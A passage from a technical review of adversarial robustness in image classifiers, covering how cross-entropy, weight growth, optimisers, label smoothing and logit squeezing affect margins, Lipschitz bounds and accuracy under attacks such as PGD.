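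Their estimates suggest that standard image sets have many unused dimensions. Three methods put the local dimension of MNIST between 13 and 38, although each image has 784 pixels. For CIFAR-10, the estimates range from 9 to 32, compared with 3,072 input dimensions.

### Cross-entropy and data away from the origin

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, show that training with cross-entropy can produce a poor boundary even for a linear classifier. Gradient descent updates the bias like any other weight, so training implicitly keeps $\|w\|^2+b^2$ small instead of $\|w\|^2$ alone. Robustness depends only on $\|w\|$, because the bias does not affect the slope.

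Two training points are enough to show this. Let $(6,1)$ be positive and $(4,1)$ negative. The best boundary is the vertical line $x_1=5$, at a distance of 1 from both points. It corresponds to the output $x_1-5$, which has a bias of −5. Since the second coordinate is always 1, splitting the −5 between the bias and the second weight gives the same outputs on both points with a smaller parameter norm. Cross-entropy training therefore converges in direction to $x_1-2.5x_2-2.5$, whose boundary is only 0.37 from each point. Subtracting the mean $(5,1)$ from both points before training makes it converge to the best boundary.

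In general, suppose that the training points all have the same component $\Delta_k$ along each of several perpendicular directions. Nar and colleagues prove that the distance from the boundary to the nearest point is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac1{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the best possible distance and $B$ is the bias after a standard rescaling. They conclude that the margin is likely to be poor when the data vary in few directions, because the sum then has many terms. But $B$ also depends on the offsets and can shrink as they grow. For the points $(6,10)$ and $(4,10)$ the same calculation gives a distance of 0.90, much closer to the best value than the 0.37 for the smaller offset.

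To connect this result with deep networks, Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes and measured the inputs to its last layer. These inputs had 84 dimensions but varied in only two when the network was trained with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation, almost all of the variation was in 20 dimensions. But a poor margin in the last layer does not by itself imply a poor margin in the input space, since the earlier layers may shrink or enlarge a perturbation.

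Their remedy, differential training, computes the loss on pairs of examples from opposite classes. For a linear classifier, it applies the logistic loss to $w\cdot(x-y)$, where $x$ is positive and $y$ is negative. Taking the difference cancels the shared offset and removes the bias from training. Nar and colleagues prove that $w$ then converges to the best direction. One then places the boundary midway between the classes. In the example above, the difference is $(2,0)$, so $w$ points along the first axis and the distance is 1 again.

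This version failed to produce large input-space margins for neural networks, so Nar and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with a squared loss that penalizes any deviation from an output gap of 1 in each pair. On planes and horses from CIFAR-10, the resulting network reached a test accuracy of 94.65%, against 93.65% with cross-entropy, and withstood much larger perturbations under the PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The two networks differed in both the pairing and the loss, and the squared loss also removes the incentive to enlarge the logits. The failure of the logistic version, which also used pairs, suggests that pairing alone did not produce the improvement. Both attacks rely on gradients, so they do not rule out some forms of gradient masking. Nar and colleagues expect other common losses to produce poor margins too when the data vary in few directions.

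### A different activation can reverse the result

The fragile networks in Frei and colleagues' theorem depend on the ReLU as well as on the loss. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep nearly the same clustered data and the same losses but change the activation. Their neuron computes

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

With $p=1$ this is an ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1 and a larger $p$, it equals the ReLU's output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and $w$, so the neuron responds weakly to inputs at a large angle to its weights. The network is still homogeneous of order 2, and the reasons for weight growth in the KKT theorem still apply.

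Suppose the positive class has six orthogonal clusters. A single neuron pointing at their average has a cosine of 0.41 with each centre. The table shows the squared norm the network needs to output 1 on all six centres, using either this neuron or a separate neuron for each cluster.

| Activation | One neuron at the average | Six separate neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $p=1$ (ReLU) | 4.9 | 12 |
| $p=2$ | 12 | 12 |
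| $p=3$ | 29.4 | 12 |

The shared neuron needs a smaller weight norm than the separate neurons with the ReLU, but a larger one at $p=3$. Min and Vidal prove that the choice between shared and separate neurons affects robustness, for classifiers that they construct by hand. With $K$ clusters in total and centres of length 1, the classifier with averaged neurons has a robust radius of about $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.32 at $K=10$. With one neuron per cluster and $p\ge2$, the radius is about 0.71 for any number of clusters.

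It was a conjecture in the 2024 work that gradient flow finds these classifiers, supported by a partial analysis and experiments. The analysis covers training from very small initial weights. While their weights are still small, the neurons turn towards the class averages with the ReLU and towards individual clusters with $p\ge3$. They then grow without changing direction. On this account, whether the direction is fragile or robust is decided before the logits become large.

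Min and Vidal trained networks with 2,000 neurons on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, and the neurons aligned as predicted. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, report that in 2025 Min and Vidal proved a robustness guarantee for gradient flow with this activation.

The benefit also appeared on data that do not fit the theory. When Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even digits from odd on MNIST, larger $p$ gave higher accuracy under attack, although the neurons did not learn individual digits. Larger $p$ also gave higher accuracy under attack in a similar test on ten artificial classes made from the 256 categories of an object-recognition data set, with features from a pretrained network.

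### A robust limit that training approaches slowly

ReLU networks can also converge to the most robust solution. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse a network with one input and two hidden neurons,

$$\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2),$$

trained with the exponential loss on a negative example at $-1$ and a positive one at $1$. The output weights stay fixed. Once the average loss falls below 0.5, gradient flow converges to the direction $(w_1,b_1,w_2,b_2)=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5)$. Between the two examples this network's output is simply $x$, so its boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both.

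Gradient descent has the same limit but takes a long time to get close to it. Late in training, each neuron is active on only one example, and the boundary is at

$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}.$$

Every step changes a neuron's weight and bias by the same amount, so training cannot correct an initial imbalance between the neurons. The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like $\ln t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that for almost every starting point the robust radius falls short of its optimum by an amount of order $1/\ln t$.

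Under a standard random initialisation, the numerator ends up at 1 or more in about 10% of the runs that fit both examples. With a numerator of 1, the boundary is within 0.1 of the optimum once the denominator reaches 10, which takes a training time of roughly $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Getting within 0.01 requires a denominator of 100 and a time of about $10^{43}$, so in practice training can reach a good boundary but not a nearly perfect one.

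Training can also make the boundary worse before improving it. Standard initialisation sets the biases to zero, which puts the boundary at 0 if both weights start with the right signs. Early training then pushes it away from 0, and the later growth of the weights slowly brings it back. This is another case where larger weights improve robustness, because they reduce the influence of the starting point. A learning rate that rises as the loss falls speeds up convergence for linear classifiers, but Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that large steps may permanently switch off neurons in a ReLU network.

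### The direction that adversarial training finds

In adversarial training, each step uses the worst permitted perturbation of every example instead of the example itself. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study it for linear classifiers when an attacker may change each coordinate by up to $c$. The worst perturbation then has an exact formula, and the loss on example $n$ becomes

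$$\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_n\,w\cdot x_n+c\|w\|_1}\right),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This loss has the same exponential tail as before. If some linear classifier gets every permitted perturbation right, the weights again grow without bound, at least logarithmically. Their direction converges to the one that maximises the Euclidean margin over all the perturbed examples. Feng and Paudice prove this for any constant step size, where earlier work needed steps that shrink exponentially with the square root of the dimension.

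Their two-point data set shows how the direction differs from that of ordinary training. Both points, $(0.5,\,0.25)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$, are positive, and $c$ is 0.25. Ordinary training converges to weights proportional to $(2,1)$, and adversarial training to weights proportional to $(1,0)$. An attacker who can change every coordinate must change each by 0.42 to fool the first classifier and by 0.5 to fool the second. If perturbations are measured by Euclidean length instead, the attacker needs 0.56 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first is more robust. Even for linear classifiers, the direction that ordinary training selects is optimal only for one way of measuring perturbations.

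The distance to the limiting direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, and Feng and Paudice use the same two points to show that this rate cannot be improved in general. Adversarial training thus changes the direction the weights converge to, but the weights still grow and their direction still converges slowly.

### Networks with random weights

Small adversarial perturbations also exist in untrained networks. Vardi and colleagues describe a series of proofs of this for ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights. Daniely and Shacham (2020) showed that such a network has a small Euclidean adversarial perturbation for any fixed input if each layer is much narrower than the one before it. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction for two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues (2021) extended the result to a large family of networks of any constant depth.

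A linear classifier with random weights shows why this happens. If its $d$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the logit $w\cdot x$ is typically about as large as $\|x\|$, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The slope is $\|w\|$, or about $\sqrt d$, because an attacker can choose a perturbation for which nothing cancels. The decision boundary is therefore about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ away from the input. For an input of length 100 with 10,000 coordinates, a perturbation of length 1 is typically enough to change the prediction. The proofs for ReLU networks must also show that such a small perturbation does not switch enough neurons on or off to invalidate this calculation.

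Multiplying all the random weights by the same constant doesn't change the result, and the proof doesn't use a loss function, so this fragility is present before training starts. Vardi and colleagues caution that trained networks are not random and may lack the properties these proofs use, so they analyse KKT points instead.

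## Measurements of norms and sensitivity during training

The robust radius depends on the size of the logit margin relative to the slope of the logits, so a measurement of growing norms means little unless the margin is measured too. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) recorded both the norms and the margin while a network trained.

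### Spectral norms and margins in AlexNet

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. They used a constant step size of 0.01 and no weight decay, batch normalisation or other regularisation. The product of the layers' operator norms kept rising after the network had classified every training image correctly, even though the gap between test and training error had levelled off. When they divided the product by the margin, the result declined during training.

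Apart from a factor of $\sqrt2$, this quotient is the reciprocal of the certified robustness radius obtained by using the product of norms as the Lipschitz constant. A declining quotient means that this guarantee did not weaken as the norms grew. However, Bartlett and colleagues were studying generalisation and did not test the network with adversarial attacks.

They also compared the margins of all the training images, after removing the effect of scale. Apart from a factor that depends only on the data, their normalised margin for an image $x$ is

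$$\frac{M(x)}{\prod_l\|W_l\|_2}\left(\sum_l\left(\frac{b_l}{\|W_l\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{-3/2},$$

where $b_l$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $W_l$. Rescaling any layer's weights leaves this quantity unchanged. The distribution of these margins settled down during training while the weights continued to grow. Weight decay at several strengths did not visibly improve it.

A network trained on random labels had raw margins similar to those of a network trained on the true labels, but much smaller normalised margins. It needed larger norms to reach those raw margins, as one would expect when similar images often carry different labels.

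### Bounds from above and below

The product of operator norms is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can rise even when the constant doesn't. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore also tracked a lower bound, the largest operator norm of the Jacobian over the training examples. The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input.

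Khromov and Singh's simplest networks had one hidden layer and no biases, and learned to classify MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. With cross-entropy and 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only 10-fold, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower fell by a factor of four. Alignment between the layers would have this effect, but they did not measure it.

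For one network of width 256, they also computed the steepest slope between any two training examples, where the slope is the distance between the network's outputs divided by the distance between the examples.

| Epoch | Largest slope at a training example | Largest slope between two training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 7.97 | 5.59 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 | 6.36 |
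| 50,000 | 19.39 | 8.84 |

Between epochs 10,000 and 50,000, the steepest slope at a single example (first column) rose by 95%, while the steepest slope between examples (second column) rose by only 39%. Because this network is homogeneous, enlarging the weights without changing their direction would have multiplied both slopes by the same factor, so the direction of the weights was still changing.

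From epoch 2,500 onwards, the lower bound grew roughly as training time to the power 0.46, nearly tripling with each tenfold increase in training time. The average slope over the training examples followed almost the same power, so the growth was not confined to a few unusual examples. Power-law growth is faster than the logarithmic growth of the margins in the theorems, but the theorems' rates apply to the long run, when the loss is already very small.

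Khromov and Singh also checked whether the lower bound misses much steeper regions between the training examples. They evaluated the slope at about a million points, including test examples and random blends of two examples, and got a value much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. In a problem with only two inputs and 45 training points, they could search the whole input region on a fine grid. The largest slope was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. The network was steepest near the decision boundary.

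### The same growth with a squared loss

Cross-entropy is not the only cause of rising sensitivity. Khromov and Singh point out that it might explain the steady growth of the bounds, because it has no minimum at finite weights. But when they trained with a squared loss, which has a finite target, the bounds also grew strongly, and over the first 83,000 epochs they were only slightly lower than with cross-entropy.

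Fitting the data is enough to make a network steeper. The networks start with small outputs, and a squared loss is minimized when they output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The target vectors of two examples from different classes are $\sqrt2$ apart. If the examples are a distance 0.5 apart, a network that fits both must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.8, several times the initial slope in the table. Cross-entropy requires the same initial increase, and making the network steeper can then reduce the loss further.

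The experiment doesn't cleanly separate these two phases. The squared-loss networks used a learning rate one-fifth that of the cross-entropy networks, and their growth became steady only after about 75,000 epochs, compared with 2,500 for cross-entropy. Much of the growth in the squared-loss networks may have come from fitting the data. It would be better to start measuring once both networks have fitted the training set and see whether growth stops in one of them.

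Khromov and Singh also measured the slope after applying softmax to the outputs of the networks trained with cross-entropy, which greatly reduced the Lipschitz estimate. Softmax alone guarantees only a twofold reduction, since Luo and colleagues prove that its exact Lipschitz constant is ½, not the 1 used in earlier work. The rest of the reduction must come from saturated probabilities at the training examples, where Khromov and Singh measured the slope.

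### Width, depth and noisy labels

Architecture can matter as much as training length. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy until the gradient was small or 5,000 epochs had passed. They then attacked the training images with PGD, using perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, and measured the largest slope again at the perturbed images.

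| Width | Largest slope at the original images | Largest slope at the attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 140 |
| 7 | 634 | 658 |
| 10 | 756 | 739 |
| 20 | 172 | 173 |
| 30 | 124 | 129 |
| 40 | 106 | 102 |

The slope peaks near a width of 11 to 12, where the network has about as many parameters as there are training images. Wider networks can fit the same images more smoothly. The test loss follows a similar curve, a pattern known as double descent. Training favored larger logits in all these networks for the same reason, yet the largest slope was seven times the smallest.

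The attack changed the largest slope by at most 6%, while stronger attacks considerably increased the loss on test images. Adversarial examples therefore did not depend on regions much steeper than those around the original training images. Each slope is a maximum over the whole training set, so it doesn't show how much the slope changed for any one image.

In Khromov and Singh's comparison of fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 neurons, the slope grew more during training in the deeper networks. According to their fitted trends, doubling the depth divided the lower bound by about 6 before training but multiplied it by about 4 afterwards, so deeper networks started out less sensitive than shallower ones and ended up more sensitive. In trained networks, the upper bound rose about tenfold with each doubling of depth, so it increasingly overstated the difference.

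On CIFAR-10, shuffling more of the labels also made convolutional networks steeper, as long as they could still fit the labels. Beyond that point, the networks became flatter again. A network that can't memorise random labels does best by predicting nearly the same thing everywhere, which gives it almost no slope.

### ImageNet classifiers and transformers

The two bounds are much further apart at larger scale. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs with cross-entropy, SGD with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0001. The upper bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training. By the end, it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, which they measured on 200,000 training images.

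The upper bound also exaggerates the rate of growth. According to Khromov and Singh's fitted trends, the lower bound rose by about 22% between epochs 60 and 90, while the upper bound rose nearly 20-fold. Both kept growing despite the weight decay and a tenfold cut in the learning rate at epoch 60. The largest slope near the data was changing slowly, so anyone who recorded only the product of operator norms would have overestimated how quickly the network was becoming more fragile.

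The lower bound could in principle miss steep regions here too. This was tested on a smaller network, ResNet-18, by blending pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these blends were larger than at ordinary images, but by a factor of less than two, which is tiny compared with the gap between the bounds.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) models the evolution of the upper bound under SGD as a random process and derives a result on unbounded growth near convergence, with numerical tests on CIFAR-10. This model can explain why the norms grow, but the ResNet-50 measurements show that the slope near the data may grow far more slowly.

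For standard transformers, the upper bound does not exist. In an attention layer, each part of the input helps determine how much weight the other parts receive, so the output depends on products of inputs and its slope can increase without limit as the inputs grow. Khromov and Singh could therefore measure only the slope near the data. They followed a 12-layer vision transformer through a single training run on ImageNet, using 50,000 images, and present the result as confirming the growth they had seen in smaller networks. Their curves show the slope of the logits but not how well the transformer withstands attacks.

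They name language as an area for future work. Results on image classifiers may not carry over to language models, partly because a text can have several continuations, which makes finite logit gaps optimal. The input is also a sequence of discrete tokens, so an attacker who replaces a word makes a jump, and the slope at the original text may be a poor guide to the resulting output.

### Training long past zero error

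Lyu and Li measured how robustness changes when training continues long after the training error reaches zero. They trained a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST. They removed all biases except those in the first layer, which keeps the network homogeneous, and used a learning rate that rises as the loss falls. They then attacked the network at five stages of the same kind of training.

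| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | $10^{-15}$ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | $10^{-20}$ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | $10^{-120}$ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-882}$ | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The normalised margin in this table is the smallest margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. It rose 21-fold while accuracy on unaltered test images fell slightly.

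Lyu and Li used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find the smallest Euclidean perturbation that fools each of five networks from successive stages of training. On the training images, robust accuracy rose at every stage for perturbations shorter than about 0.3. For longer ones, the last network was sometimes no better than those from the middle of training, but it was always clearly better than the first. On the test images, the five networks were almost indistinguishable for perturbations shorter than about 0.2. For longer ones, robust accuracy rose steadily over the first four networks, and the last was again clearly better than the first.

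The losses and normalised margins together show that most of the increase in the margin came from a better weight direction rather than larger weights. The loss is roughly $e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the smallest margin. Allowing for the number of images and classes, $M$ must have been between 12 and 36 after 38 epochs and about 2,030 after 10,000 epochs, so it grew between about 56-fold and 170-fold. The better direction accounts for a factor of 21, which leaves a factor of about three to eight for the product of the four layer norms. If this growth was spread evenly across the layers, each norm rose by only 30% to 70%.

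Robustness improved much less than the normalised margin. Lyu and Li suggest that the slope near the data also changed during training. This would fit the MNIST1D measurements, in which the steepest slope at an example grew more than the steepest slope between examples. Lyu and Li also note that limiting the Lipschitz constant during long training might improve robustness more.

Gradient masking might in principle explain part of the measured improvement, although the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logit gap instead of cross-entropy. The curves also kept their shapes and order when Lyu and Li varied the attack's learning rate and other settings. Repeating the attack on rescaled logits would be a more direct check for masking.

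Ordinary training would hardly have reached the later stages. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs, but its normalised margin was only 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. The accelerated run had passed that value well before epoch 935. Lyu and Li saw the normalised margin rise on CIFAR-10 too, but they attacked only the MNIST network, so the evidence that longer training improves robustness comes from a rather easy data set.

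### SGD compared with Adam and RMSProp

Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, found a pattern that appears to support the opposite conclusion. They trained image classifiers on seven data sets with SGD and with Adam and RMSProp, which both adjust the step size for each weight. For each optimiser, they tried many learning rates and kept the network with the best validation accuracy.

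Each cell below gives the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, followed by the accuracy on perturbed test images, averaged over random noise and two kinds of adversarial attack. Perturbation sizes differ between data sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Data set | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.8; 78.0% | 5.8; 65.6% | 6.2; 63.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.8; 78.0% | 8.1; 67.6% | 5.1; 71.3% |
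| CIFAR-10 | 26.8; 63.2% | 28.7; 57.7% | 37.8; 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4; 55.7% | 41.9; 45.3% | 41.7; 47.6% |
| SVHN | 22.7; 69.1% | 30.5; 65.6% | 28.3; 65.4% |
| Caltech101 | 18.5; 71.4% | 26.2; 55.0% | 45.8; 53.2% |
| Imagenette | 24.0; 67.6% | 28.6; 58.9% | 27.1; 58.0% |

SGD gave the smallest bound on the Lipschitz constant and the highest robust accuracy on every data set, although all three optimizers had similar accuracy on unaltered images. Ma and colleagues conclude that the smaller Lipschitz constants explain the better robustness. Between Adam and RMSProp, the optimizer with the smaller bound had higher robust accuracy on five of the seven data sets.

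The size of the bound is a poor predictor of how much robust accuracy is lost. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was less than 4% above SGD's, but its robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower. On Caltech101, RMSProp's bound was 75% above Adam's, but its robust accuracy was less than 2 points lower. The bound is also loose because it is a product over layers. The comparison does not divide it by the margin, so larger logits alone could raise it.

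Ma and colleagues support their explanation with an analysis of linear regression. Natural images contain frequencies that a classifier hardly needs, such as very fine patterns of low intensity. In the simplest version of their model, one frequency never occurs in the data. Gradient descent leaves the weight for that frequency at its initial value, as with the subspace data that Melamed and colleagues studied. Sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, moves every pixel's weight by the same amount, which can also change the weight for the missing frequency. Training never corrects this change, but an attacker can exploit it by adding that frequency to the input.

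For a perturbation of length $\epsilon$, the loss that an attacker can cause in this model is $\tfrac12\epsilon^2\|w\|^2$. In a numerical example with three frequencies, this loss was about 15% higher for the weights that sign gradient descent found than for those from gradient descent. Smaller weights are more robust here because the regression targets fix the size of the outputs on the data, so any extra length must come from directions that aren't needed to fit the data. Classification with cross-entropy doesn't fix the output size, so although the example explains how an optimiser can select a fragile direction, it doesn't show that enlarging a classifier's weights makes it fragile.

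Ma and colleagues report consistent results for vision transformers and an audio data set. These tests measure the robustness of transformers, but they compare finished models and do not track how weights or logits grow during training.

### Scale, direction and training time

In both groups of experiments, several things change at once. A network trained for longer has larger weights and a different direction. Changing the optimiser also changes the direction, the final size of the logits and the number of steps needed to fit the data. A correlation between norms and robustness could come from any of these changes.

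The linear classifier from the section on rescaling shows how such a correlation can mislead. Scaling its weights from $(3,4)$ to $(30,40)$ raised its slope to 50 without moving the boundary. If further training changed the weights to $(50,0)$, the slope would stay at 50, but the distance from $(1,1)$ to the boundary would fall from 1.4 to 1. Robustness would then have fallen as the weights grew, but only because their direction changed.

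Rescaling whole layers of Lyu and Li's homogeneous network does not move its decision boundaries, so no further experiment is needed to determine the effect of scale. If the attacks measured the increase in robustness correctly, it must come from changes in the direction of the weights.

A similar check for any pair of networks is to divide each network's logits by its own typical margin and then compare the slopes near the data. If Ma and colleagues' networks had still differed after this step, the overall size of the logits could not have caused the difference. The optimiser's choice of direction, the learning rate or the length of training still could have, and separating these requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

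## Experiments that change the labels, the loss or the logits

If growing logits make a network easy to attack, training that limits their growth should make it more robust. Several groups have tested this by smoothing the labels, penalising or bounding the logits, or replacing cross-entropy with another loss. All of these changes also affect the direction of the weights, so a gain in robustness would not prove that large logits were the problem. A network with small logits that is still easy to fool is clearer evidence, because it shows that small logits are not enough for robustness.

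### Finite optimal logits

For label smoothing, which spreads a share $\varepsilon$ of the target probability over all $K$ classes, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss in terms of the gaps $M_i$ between the correct logit and each of the others:

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_i e^{-M_i}\Bigr)+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_i M_i.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps widen, while the second term rises. If all the gaps are equal, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(K/\varepsilon-K+1)$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each other class, and the optimal gap is $\ln 91$, or about 4.5. Fu and colleagues measured logits in trained networks that span roughly the predicted gap.

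| Smoothing share $\varepsilon$ | Optimal gap, ten classes | Measured range of logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | −5.00 to 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | −0.55 to 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.30 to 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 |

Logit squeezing adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$ to the cross-entropy, where $z$ is the vector of logits. Kanai and colleagues show in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that, at the optimum, the correct logit equals $(1-p_y)/\lambda$ and every other logit equals $-p_i/\lambda$, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of class $i$ and $y$ is the correct class. With ten classes and $\lambda=0.5$, this gives logits of 1.34 and −0.15, a gap of 1.49 and a confidence of 33%. A weaker penalty of $\lambda=0.05$ gives a gap of 3.8 and a confidence of 83%.

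Squared loss with targets of 1 and 0 has an optimal gap of 1. Dividing the logits of an ordinary network by 20 would bring its gaps into the same range without moving its decision boundary. These methods can therefore help only if they reduce the slope of the logits by a larger factor than they reduce the gap.

### Logit gap and input gradient

Adversarially trained networks do have small logits. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, looked for the reason with an estimate of how far an attacker has to change each pixel. Suppose that the correct logit $z_y$ and a wrong logit $z_i$ both change linearly with the input. The wrong class then catches up once every pixel has moved by

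$$r=\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\|_1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute slopes of the logit gap over all pixels. The linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$ has a gap of 7 at $(1,1)$ and slopes that add up to 7, so $r=1$. Lowering both coordinates by 1 reaches the boundary at $(0,0)$. As with the certified radius, scaling the weights leaves $r$ unchanged.

Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training narrowed the logit gap on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 but shrank the gradient in the denominator much more. If the gap falls to a third and the gradient to a tenth, for example, an attacker has to change each pixel more than three times as much. The gap narrows partly because the task is harder, and a network that gets some perturbed training images wrong has a lower cross-entropy if it is less confident.

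The estimate worked well for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It predicted that 55.0% of the images would survive a one-step attack of 8/255 per pixel, and 56.2% did. On MNIST, where the attack could change each pixel by 0.3, it predicted 56.7% but 95.3% survived.

Small logits may thus be a by-product of robustness, so Shafahi and colleagues tested whether reducing them directly would also reduce the gradient. On MNIST, label smoothing alone reduced the gradient, but the logit gap also collapsed and robustness fell slightly. Networks with smoothing shares of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95 all had 0% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy to 77% at a share of 0.2, whereas noise without smoothing gave at most 14%.

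On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing with noise appeared to beat adversarial training, with 52.3% accuracy against 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.9%, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network against this longer attack.

### Logit squeezing under stronger attacks

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced logit squeezing together with penalties that make the logits of two images more alike. They reported that one of these penalties, applied only to unaltered images, was competitive with adversarial training on two data sets.

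Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such networks with Gaussian noise and tried many settings of PGD. The stronger attack in the table takes more and larger steps. The strongest also restarts from 10,000 random points on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10, and an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails.

| Data set and training | Default PGD | Stronger PGD | With restarts |
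|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Ordinary networks had 0% accuracy in all these tests. The CIFAR-10 attacks could change each pixel by 16/255, twice the usual limit, which explains the low values for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, squeezing had much higher accuracy than adversarial training under the default attack, but lower accuracy under the strongest attack.

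Mosbach and colleagues found that the loss of the squeezed networks had many local maxima around an image, where PGD can stop without having fooled the network. This form of gradient masking differs from the vanishing gradients that large logits produce. The local maxima also hamper SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the loss at random nearby points instead of computing the gradient. Under SPSA, the squeezed networks kept an accuracy of 54.1% on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, far higher than under the strongest PGD attack, so high accuracy under such an attack is weak evidence of robustness.

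### Label smoothing under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues obtained a more extreme result with label smoothing alone. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with a smoothing share of 0.9 and attacked it with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. An ordinary network of the same shape had 0% accuracy under PGD.

| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
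| PGD, cross-entropy, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, logit gap, 20 steps | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| PGD, a new target class at each restart | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| PGD with automatic step size, cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 starting points with diverse logits | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made for an ordinary network | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Replacing the cross-entropy in the attack with the logit gap made almost no difference, so vanishing softmax gradients cannot be the explanation here. The choice of starting point mattered much more. Going from 10 steps to 20 smaller ones raised the measured accuracy from 64.01% to 74.83%, although more steps should help an attacker. Fu and colleagues suggest that larger steps help an attack escape from a wrong direction near the image.

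The attack in the last row uses no gradients from the smoothed network. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network fooled the smoothed one on more than 90% of images, so the smoothed network still had adversarial examples within the permitted distance, and smoothing mostly prevented PGD from finding them.

### Kanai and colleagues' test of the whole chain

Kanai and colleagues examine each step of the argument, from the loss to the logits, the layer norms and the attacks. They first prove that one-hot labels make the optimal logits infinite and leave the logit function without a finite Lipschitz constant. On the training images, the infinite logit gaps could in principle compensate for the lack of a finite constant, but adversarial examples lie outside the training data, where such a function's behaviour is hard to predict.

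One experiment tested whether small logits improve robustness by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with eight strengths each of label smoothing and logit squeezing. Robust accuracy, measured with 100 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 4/255, was almost zero whenever the average length of the logit vector on unaltered images exceeded about seven.

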